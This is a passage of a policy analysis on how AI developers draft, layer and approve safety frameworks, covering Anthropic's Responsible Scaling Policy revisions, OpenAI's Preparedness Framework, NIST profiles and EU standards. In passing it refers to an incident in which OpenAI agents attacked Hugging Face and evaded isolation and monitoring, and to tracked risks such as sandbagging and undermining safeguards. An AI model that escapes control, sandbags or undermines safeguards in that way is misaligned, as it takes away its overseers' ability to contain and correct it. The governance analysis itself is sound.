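| Role | What they learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Which controls failed, in what order, and who never got the warning | Weaknesses in systems that haven't failed yet |
| Red-teamer | Ways around a safeguard that no criminal has tried | What a rule costs ordinary users |
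| Misuse investigator | What abusers actually attempt | Misuse outside the company's view, and harm the model causes on its own |
| Deployment engineer | Which tools and permissions staff and customers really turn on | How a determined attacker would exploit them |

No one listed in the table sees the whole system. Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI teams had each noticed part of what the agents were doing. A drafting group with a member from each team would have given them a reason to talk, and might have connected the two observations.

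Outsiders know far more about who approves a safety framework than about who drafts it. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy proposes updates, but outsiders can't tell from this whether a red-teamer has seen the text. Google DeepMind put three names on the post announcing its September 2025 revision, but those people may not have written it.

Anthropic's October 2024 changes followed problems its staff had encountered while running evaluations, and OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules followed its investigation of the July incident. Field experience evidently informed both texts, which is some indirect evidence that operators helped write them. But a manager could also have read a report and drafted the changes alone, and that would produce rules of different quality.

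A company could show whether people with field experience helped draft a revision by publishing the roles, without names, of everyone who worked on it and noting whether anyone who runs the affected systems objected. This would take almost no effort and disclose no secrets.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and moved senior staff into other teams to handle areas such as biological and cyber risk (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

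An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not dispute that subjects were assigned to senior people in existing teams. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Next Web also admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its original article.

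On the critical reading, OpenAI lost the only group that looked at every kind of catastrophic risk together, and people in the teams that build its products now judge how dangerous those products are. The change came during a wider upheaval. Stan (2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*) reported in July that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, one for controlling AI much smarter than people and one for preparing for human-level AI.

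On the favourable reading, moving specialists next to the engineers gives the specialists fresher knowledge and more influence over what gets built, whereas a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. The Next Web adds that OpenAI restricted its next model in August, so some part of the company could still slow a release.

The favourable reading is convincing for rules that set thresholds in a single subject. A biologist who works with the people building a biology model should write a better biological threshold than one who reads their reports. The favourable reading is less convincing for rules on isolation, monitoring and stopping a run, which apply to every subject and were the ones that failed in July. Jain could bring the specialists together to write those rules, but someone would have to be given that job.

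The former team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and held the role for about five months. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, so the company can still ask him about the reasoning behind a clause. OpenAI announced its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, the same day as the denial, and should have said then who was writing it.

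### Evaluators from outside

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator embedded in a company for a period of time can watch how people use a safeguard, which an outsider who tests a finished model can't.

Such evaluators would be valuable reviewers of a draft, since they would know the practice and would not be writing rules for their own work. But access to systems does not by itself give them a role in drafting. Companies should show them proposed changes early and let them publish any objections, subject to a short delay for security. A sensible maximum would be 30 business days, the EU Code's limit on delaying evaluators' findings.

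Evaluators can lose their independence. One who shares an office with a team for two years may come to see its shortcuts as normal, and one whose employer depends on the developer's fees has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The evaluator's own organisation should therefore choose which evaluators to send and rotate them regularly, even though each replacement has to learn the systems.

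### Permanent authors, rotations, secondments and panels

Ways of bringing field experience into the writing differ mainly in how recent the experience is and how much time people have to use it. A rotation is a regular post that operators fill in turn, while a secondment lends someone for a single project.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent author | Remembers why each clause exists and keeps terms consistent | Loses touch with the work |
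| One-year rotation | Has time to learn to draft | Leaves soon after becoming good at it |
| Three-month secondment | Brings recent experience | May spend a month learning, and then returns to a manager who dislikes the rule |
| Review panel | Covers many settings at little cost | Reacts to the text and may not notice what it leaves out |

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 during a three-month secondment and 8 during a one-year rotation. An author who stopped running agents two years ago would have last worked with agents that could complete tasks only a 64th as long as today's. Experience goes out of date more slowly than these figures suggest, because some lessons change little. For example, people clicked through warnings long before AI agents existed. Knowledge of what a particular agent does when left running overnight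 goes out of date much faster.

Most developers would probably do best to have a permanent author and a seconded operator write the guidance together, then have a panel of people who still run the systems review the draft. The Army comes close to this with its standing directorate, specialist schools and rounds of comments. Creed led the directorate in both 2021 and 2026, so it also had someone who could remember why earlier authors chose particular wording.

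A small company can't spare that many people. At the invented company, one of the two drafters could come from the night shift and the other from security testing, and a day-shift engineer could read the draft. Nobody would need a new post. The company would have to reduce the drafters' normal work for those three weeks, or the night-shift operator would attend the first meeting and miss the rest.

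### How experience can mislead a drafter

People tend to generalise from the setting they know. The Army is learning a great deal from Ukraine, but its next war may involve different terrain, distances and opponents. An AI red-teamer who works with safeguards switched off sees very different behaviour from an engineer who supports the public product. OpenAI estimates the difference can exceed a hundredfold. A rule based only on the red-teamer's experience might shut down harmless customer work, and one based only on the engineer's would be far too weak for a research cluster. The drafting group should include someone from a second setting, and each rule should name the settings it covers.

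Drafters who have just been through an incident tend to write a rule against that incident. Hale and colleagues describe how accidents lead regulators to add detailed action rules, which make the rules as a whole longer and harder to follow. After an agent escapes through a software flaw, an incident responder may want to ban the flawed software, although the next agent will probably use another route. The group should test a proposed rule against several older near misses and at least one hypothetical case. If the rule would have stopped only the latest incident, it belongs in a list of temporary fixes.

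The hardest problem is that operators may defend their own shortcuts. The Australian workers who reported taking low-risk shortcuts had judged the risk themselves, and many were probably right. Excluding them from the drafting would lose what they know. It would be better to let them explain why a step doesn't work, and have someone who doesn't benefit from dropping it decide what should replace it.

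At the invented company, the night engineer proposes letting the agent delete anything in its temporary folder. This would remove 600 pointless approvals and make the engineer's shift much easier. The security tester objects that the agent could move a customer's records into the folder and delete them. They agree that the agent may delete only files it created that night, and that the software must keep a copy of each for a week.

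## Drafting text that can be changed in parts

The night engineer and the security tester have agreed on a specific rule for deletions. They could have written a broader one, such as "the agent must not destroy information the company may need". Software can enforce the specific rule, but it may stop fitting as soon as the agent gets new work. The broader rule will still make sense in five years, but two managers could disagree now about what it allows.

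### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments should use principles or rules to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A principle states an aim, such as making AI systems safe and secure, while a rule states what to do, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities under a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would achieve the aim, but they take more work to enforce because somebody has to interpret them in each case.

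Schuett and colleagues see a spectrum between principles and specific rules, and the right point on it can differ from one requirement to the next. They recommend that governments begin with principles, closely supervise how developers comply, and quickly build their own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

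A company's own framework usually lacks close supervision. A principle can bind a company if a regulator interprets it, but if the company alone interprets it, the principle allows nearly anything the company can justify to itself. California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but its officials will struggle to enforce a vague one. A voluntary framework therefore needs more specific rules than a well-supervised law on the same subject, even though the company will have to revise them more often.

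How often people apply the text also matters. At the invented company, judging every deletion by hand would take five hours a night. The two engineers spent about 240 hours drafting, so a rule that software can apply saves time overall if it lasts more than 48 nights. The decision whether to release a new model comes up a few times a year, so settling it in advance saves little time. A firm rule is still useful there because executives will make the decision under commercial pressure.

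### A stable core and faster annexes

Authors can put principles and rules in separate layers and revise them on different schedules. The core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into more detailed outcomes. A profile applies the core to a particular setting. In July 2024, eighteen months after the core, NIST published a profile for generative AI. It covers twelve risks, including confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and links suggested actions to outcomes in the core. NIST could add the profile without changing the core text.

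NIST also distinguishes a current profile, which records what an organisation achieves now, from a target profile, which records what it wants to achieve. Many safety frameworks mix existing safeguards with plans, and would be easier to read if they separated the two. But NIST's core is easier to keep current than a developer's framework because it is voluntary and general enough to fit almost any organisation, which also makes it very hard to violate.

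Layers shorten the lag if most changes affect only the part that is easy to revise. Suppose an organisation with annual reviews and an average lag of nine months keeps that schedule for its core. It reviews an annex every month and revises it in two weeks, so the annex has an average lag of one month. If four changes in five affect only the annex, the average lag over all changes is 2.6 months. Changes to the core can still take up to 15 months, so the organisation needs to predict fairly well which parts will change.

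A clause belongs in the core if changing it would change what the organisation has promised, and in an annex if it only describes how to keep that promise with today's technology. Anthropic's first policy had too much in the core. It specified that 1% of computing power should go to elicitation, and it relied on tests set in advance. Anthropic replaced these with general requirements in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is a good reason not to require board approval of the tests, but Anthropic could still have listed them in a public annex so that outsiders had something specific to check.

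### What Anthropic's if-then commitments required

Anthropic built its original policy from conditional commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone create a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Under version 2, Anthropic tested the model, assessed the safeguards, and then either continued or had to "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail. It deliberately left the later levels vague, hoping to add detail once it knew more about the models that would need them.

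Anthropic replaced this design in February 2026 and published an assessment of what it had achieved. The commitments had pushed Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real, but this mostly did not happen.

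Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

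Anthropic also changed the policy because it thought that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. RAND, a US research institute, had described its top security standard, intended to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

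The argument from impossibility is much stronger than the argument from ambiguity. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, so the if-then design could work despite uncertainty as long as the safeguards were practical, but not if it required a safeguard that nobody knew how to build. Anthropic considered defining the fourth and fifth levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

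### What moved in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each capability threshold, a table lists the company's own plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Earlier policy | From version 3.0 |
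|---|---|---|
| Third-level protections, already in place | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | Required at a later level | Recommended for the industry |
| An argument that Anthropic has reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level | Required | Recommended for the industry, with some of the analysis possible in Risk Reports |
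| Plans for stronger safeguards | Later levels, mostly undefined | Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Assessment of risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports that also cover overall risk and whether the benefits justify it |

Moving a requirement to the Roadmap weakens it even if its wording stays the same, because missing a goal embarrasses the company but does not break its policy. But the Roadmap includes goals with dates, which the old fourth level never did.

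At least one of those goals has produced a result. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, and said it was only moderately confident it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. The company judged its own success, but it had named the comparison in advance, which made the goal harder to reinterpret later.

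The same goal also shows a weakness of layered text. The policy's table describes the goal as internal testing of "our deployment safeguards" in general, but the Roadmap's version covers only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The narrower wording prevails because a footnote says the table is just an overview and adds no separate plans. Someone who reads only the policy would expect more than Anthropic set out to do. A summary in one layer should repeat the limits set in the other.

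### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund take this to imply a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that language.

The promise to pause had always had an exception. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Version 2 widened it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have thought the pause was unconditional.

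What remains is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and it requires delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
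- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until it at least matches their safeguards, as far as it can tell.

Suppose instead that Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless competitor is three months behind. The first case doesn't apply because a competitor is close, and the second doesn't apply because that competitor's safeguards are weak. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, though this may well be the most likely and most dangerous situation. It promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than promising to pause.

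Under the old text, Anthropic would have had to invoke its exception to continue in this situation. The final decision might be the same now, but the company no longer has to defend a departure from its own rule. However, it must get explicit approval for the Risk Report from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway.

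### Honesty or a broken promise

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal-capacity post published on the day of the release, defends the change. Its author argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

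Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that any extra risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option, and note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

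Critics object to both the change and the new text. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The post describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so readers ultimately have to trust the company.

Nathan Calvin later included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included supporting California's Senate Bill 53, aggressively filtering biology requests, and delaying the model Mythos. These examples show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a real loss for safety, but not that the policy would require it to do so again.

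The defence is persuasive on the pause, but less so on the written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks of automated research to an acceptable level. Writing that argument takes staff time but doesn't force a company to fall behind its competitors. Anthropic could have promised that, if it couldn't make the argument, it would say so publicly and explain why it was continuing anyway.

### Repairing a threshold

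Anthropic's new policy merged two earlier thresholds for AI research into one. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Within weeks, readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 ruled out the productivity reading.

A company could have crossed the threshold on one of the two readings and still be far from it on the other. For example, if the rate of progress rises with the square root of researchers' output, doubling their output speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. Doubling the rate of progress would require four times the output.

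Anthropic says it had always intended the stricter reading, so it described the edit as a clarification. In its update log, it wrote that neither of the changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the substance. It was a little more candid in the policy's own changelog, where it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The edit was still a material change for anyone who had relied on the other reading.

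In May, version 3.3 of the RSP replaced the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier wording as covering help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can do the work, from design to deployment, of a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

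Footnotes in the current policy pin down most of the vague words:

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| A small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Otherwise | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

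The last definition uses a fixed baseline of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every new model would seem to add only a little, and the industry could reach a dangerous level without any single model crossing the threshold.

The new threshold is probably harder to reach, though. A model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing the specialist, and the earlier wording seems to have covered that. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification in a system card but wrote in the policy's own log that it "revises" the threshold. "Revises" is the better description. The new wording may well fit the danger more closely, but readers judging whether Anthropic had loosened its rules would want to know that the meaning had changed.

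Small repairs can also change the effect of other clauses. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model using the AI research threshold, and uses the term to decide when it must delay for competitors and when it must seek an outside review. The July edit to that threshold ruled out steady or slowing progress, so it also narrowed when the promises about delay and review apply, though this isn't in the changelog. Before editing a definition, authors should search for every clause that uses it and list those clauses in the changelog.

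### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Zinner traces how Anthropic's wording changed across three stock-market filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past and might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold.

The *Financial Times* reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

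- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically
- make its internal jailbreak testing better than its bug bounty
- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with outside review.

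Anthropic had already met the goal on jailbreak testing and launched the security projects in the spring. Nothing on the list requires it to stop or slow down. Under the old policy, the company would have needed stronger safeguards before continuing past a similar threshold, unless it used its exception.

The dispute over timing shows how hard it is to apply a precise threshold to an uncertain estimate. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed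 it.

Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough for 1.97 and 2 to justify different safeguards. The policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder measures, and Anthropic should do so. For example, an outside review at an estimated 1.5 would have begun well before anyone needed to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The November decision also revealed a mismatch between two parts of the policy. In the table, Anthropic promises outside review of Risk Reports once the threshold is met. The detailed clause requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models rather than its newest released one, the table calls for a review but the detailed clause may not. The mismatch has had little practical effect so far because METR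 is already reviewing the company's work, but it would matter if Anthropic ever wanted to avoid a review.

Further changes are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic was considering updating the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a blog post that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

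The waiting period is the sort of specific rule that version 3.0 otherwise avoids. An auditor with access to the company's records could check it by comparing two dates. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, so its length suits an annex. The ban on using a new model immediately belongs in the policy itself, along with a minimum wait that managers can't shorten when a competitor releases something better.

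### OpenAI's framework and Model Spec

OpenAI made its 2025 Preparedness Framework easier to extend by publishing the criteria for deciding which AI abilities to track. An ability must create a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI can therefore add a tracked category without redesigning the whole document, and outsiders can argue that an ability meets the criteria.

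The research categories have no thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

Nobody can apply a threshold without a measurement, but requiring a risk to be measurable means that the least understood dangers get the weakest rules. The agents' actions in the Hugging Face incident were close to what OpenAI had listed under undermining safeguards. A research category should have a default precaution, such as monitoring every long run, that applies until someone develops a test. It should also have a date by which OpenAI must either set a threshold or explain why it still can't.

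Like Anthropic's old exception, OpenAI's clause on rivals lets the company start with a firm requirement and loosen it later. Anthropic now starts with fewer requirements and adds some if its competitors are careful or far behind. OpenAI's arrangement is better for outsiders, because loosening the rule requires a public act that journalists and regulators can question. But a company that wants to use the clause still has a reason to play down the extra risk, which is the incentive that worried Anthropic. An outside reviewer could check the company's account of that risk before the adjustment takes effect.

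OpenAI's Model Spec has moved towards principles. Earlier editions relied heavily on a chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions above those of users. In October 2026 OpenAI redesigned the document around five values.

Values suit this document better than they would suit a safety framework. A model gets requests that no drafter could have listed, and OpenAI can test how it interprets a value by running it on thousands of examples. If the answers are poor, the company can revise the examples or the training without changing the value. It can't run the same kind of test on how a board of directors would interpret "acceptable risk" when a competitor is ahead. Some model behaviour still needs a firm rule, particularly where a single mistake could be catastrophic or where a persuasive user might talk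 the model into weighing the values differently.

### One clause drafted three ways

The engineers at the invented company could write their deletion clause as a principle, a specific rule, or a core with an annex.

| Draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Principle | The agent must not destroy information that the company may need. |
| Specific rule | The agent may delete only files that it created that night. The software keeps a copy of each for seven days. |
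| Core | The agent may change or delete something only if the company can restore it for at least seven days afterwards. It may act only on the systems listed in the annex, and only in the ways listed there. |
| Annex | Temporary folder: the agent may create files and delete those it created that night. The software keeps a copy of each. |

In March, the company connects the agent to its customer database so that it can correct addresses overnight. Each correction overwrites the old address.

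The principle covers the new work, but people disagree about what it requires. The sales manager sees no need to keep a customer's old address, while the company's lawyer wants to keep it because the company sent invoices there. The agent overwrites 900 addresses before they agree.

The specific rule governs only deleting files, and the agent hasn't deleted any, so the software allows every correction. The company is left with no copy of the old addresses, and nobody notices that the rule has failed because the logs show full compliance.

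Under the layered draft, the software blocks the agent on the first night because the database isn't in the annex. An engineer proposes a new entry that lets the agent change addresses if the database keeps the previous value for 30 days. The security tester tries restoring a few old addresses, and the head of security approves the entry two days later. Some customers' addresses stay wrong for those two days, which does little harm here but could do a lot if the agent were doing urgent work.

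The layered draft works only if the seven-day minimum stays in the core. If it were in the annex, an engineer short of storage could reduce it to an hour. The company could still restore what the agent had changed within that hour, but the day shift would find mistakes too late. The storage method, the folder and the list of permitted actions can change without weakening the commitment to keep the agent's changes reversible.

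Some new uses would still need a change to the core. For example, no annex entry can allow the company's agent to email customers by itself, because nobody can take back an email that a customer has read.

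## Reviewing and approving a revision

The invented company's lawyers and responsible executive take four weeks to approve the new deletion rule, though they could read it in an hour. They may spend some of that time finding mistakes. For the rest, the draft waits for a meeting or sits in someone's inbox.

Suppose the security tester spends an afternoon running the draft against last week's logs before anyone signs it. The test reveals a problem that another three weeks with the lawyers would not have. The annex lets the agent delete files it created "that night", but the software compares calendar dates, so after midnight it would block the agent from deleting any file created before midnight. Fixing this takes one line of code.

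### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is responsible for carrying out. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

The Trust must approve some decisions made under the policy, such as Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report, but the board can change the policy itself against the Trust's advice. The directors have a reason to listen, because the Trust chooses some of them. Requiring the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a commitment would still be safer, because the chief executive who proposes the change is also responsible for the company's commercial results.

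Anthropic requires outside review of some Risk Reports but not of the policy's own text, so most outsiders first see a revision after the board has approved it. When a Risk Report needs outside review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in the company.

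The threshold for AI research in version 3.0 could be read in two ways, and it was in force for 37 days before Anthropic corrected it. A few outside readers with a draft could probably have found the ambiguity within a week.

The company needed only those 37 days to hear from readers, draft the correction, get the board's approval and publish the result. Two more versions followed at intervals of 27 days, so the board evidently doesn't save policy changes for quarterly meetings. But these were small edits, and Anthropic hasn't published how long the board spent on the complete rewrite in February.

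### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a different process for approving changes to each of its two frameworks. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a change. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and leadership can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI reasonably wanted to prevent the group from stalling a decision indefinitely. But leadership may want to weaken a safeguard, and a member who objects depends on leadership for reappointment. Sending written objections straight to the board would help without giving the group a veto.

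OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists seven possible sources of a proposed revision, including the advisory group, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework doesn't specify who gives final approval.

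| Document | Who can propose a change | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a consultant | Board |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, though the board can reverse it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Seven named posts or groups | Legal department, with other staff | Not specified |

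Sending only material updates to a board saves directors from reading spelling corrections, but someone has to decide which updates are material. Anthropic avoids that decision by sending every change to its board. Small corrections may then wait until there are enough of them to be worth the directors' time.

In 2025, OpenAI also said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached "Critical" capability. Astra reached that level in September 2026, with the old text still in force. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so it didn't break a firm promise, but it had correctly foreseen that the text would need more work by then. A clause barring further training of such a model until the board had approved the update would have given the revision priority.

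The Preparedness Framework has a fast track that lets the advisory group handle a report urgently when a severe risk develops quickly. It speeds up decisions about a model, and its description doesn't mention changes to the framework. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That is looser than the framework's 2025 text, which has the group review every covered deployment, though the November post also discusses stages before deployment.

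Less is public about approval at Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has one section on governance structure and another on updates. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, the governance section was new in that version. In the company's announcement, Flynn and colleagues credit work with experts in industry, academia and government, but don't name the experts or say who approved the text.

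None of the three companies publishes the date a draft went to its approvers. Adding that date to each changelog would let outsiders tell whether a delay came from drafting or approval.

### European standards by consensus

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021.

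The process has five main steps:

1. A working group of experts writes a draft.
2. National standards bodies consult at home, send comments and vote, normally over 12 weeks. This step is called the enquiry.
3. The working group deals with the comments.
4. National bodies vote on the final text, normally over eight weeks.
5. The European Commission assesses the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

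In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025. The draft on quality management was the first to reach the enquiry, on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures aimed at having the standards available by the end of 2026.

EU lawmakers then changed the duties themselves. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the National Law Review, the AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026.

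| What was due | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| The standards | 30 April 2025 | End of 2026, as a target |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change took effect six days before the first set of duties would have applied. Companies had known about the proposal for eight months, but careful ones still had to prepare for the original date in case lawmakers failed to agree, so they spent more than companies that had done nothing.

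Several causes of the delay had little to do with slow committees. The Commission made its request before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, so the experts began writing while its text was still changing. They also couldn't simply adopt international standards, because many of those help an organisation manage risks to itself. The Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and few engineers had written technical requirements for fundamental rights before.

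Other causes were more ordinary. Most of the experts have full-time jobs elsewhere, and companies, unions, consumer groups and national bodies with different interests had to broadly agree. The request also covered ten subjects at once, so several groups needed the same specialists.

This slowness has some value because the standards carry legal weight. A loophole in a recognised standard would let every company in Europe claim that it had followed the law, while a loophole in a company's internal rule affects only that company.

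Even so, more than three and a half years is a very long time for a technical rule about AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 196 days, which is METR's slower estimate, it would grow about a hundredfold between the request and the end of 2026. The parts of the standards that describe a process, such as how to identify and record risks, will stay useful longer than the parts that name particular tests.

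One of the emergency measures lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without the final vote. This saves at least the eight weeks of voting and keeps the step that produces the most comments. But the working group changes the text after the enquiry, and nobody outside the group would formally approve those changes. A good compromise would be to show national bodies only the changes, and hold the vote if enough bodies object within two weeks.

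CEN and CENELEC also had small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. A small group writes faster, but it is more likely to miss a problem that a consumer group or a small company would have raised. The broader committee should therefore have time to read the small group's draft, so that the faster process does not remove this check.

### Faster public routes

NIST is trying to shorten the first step. Under its "zero drafts" project, announced in 2025, it collects public comments, writes a rough draft, and gives that to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation of AI models and data, and methods for testing AI. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for the testing standard and took comments until September.

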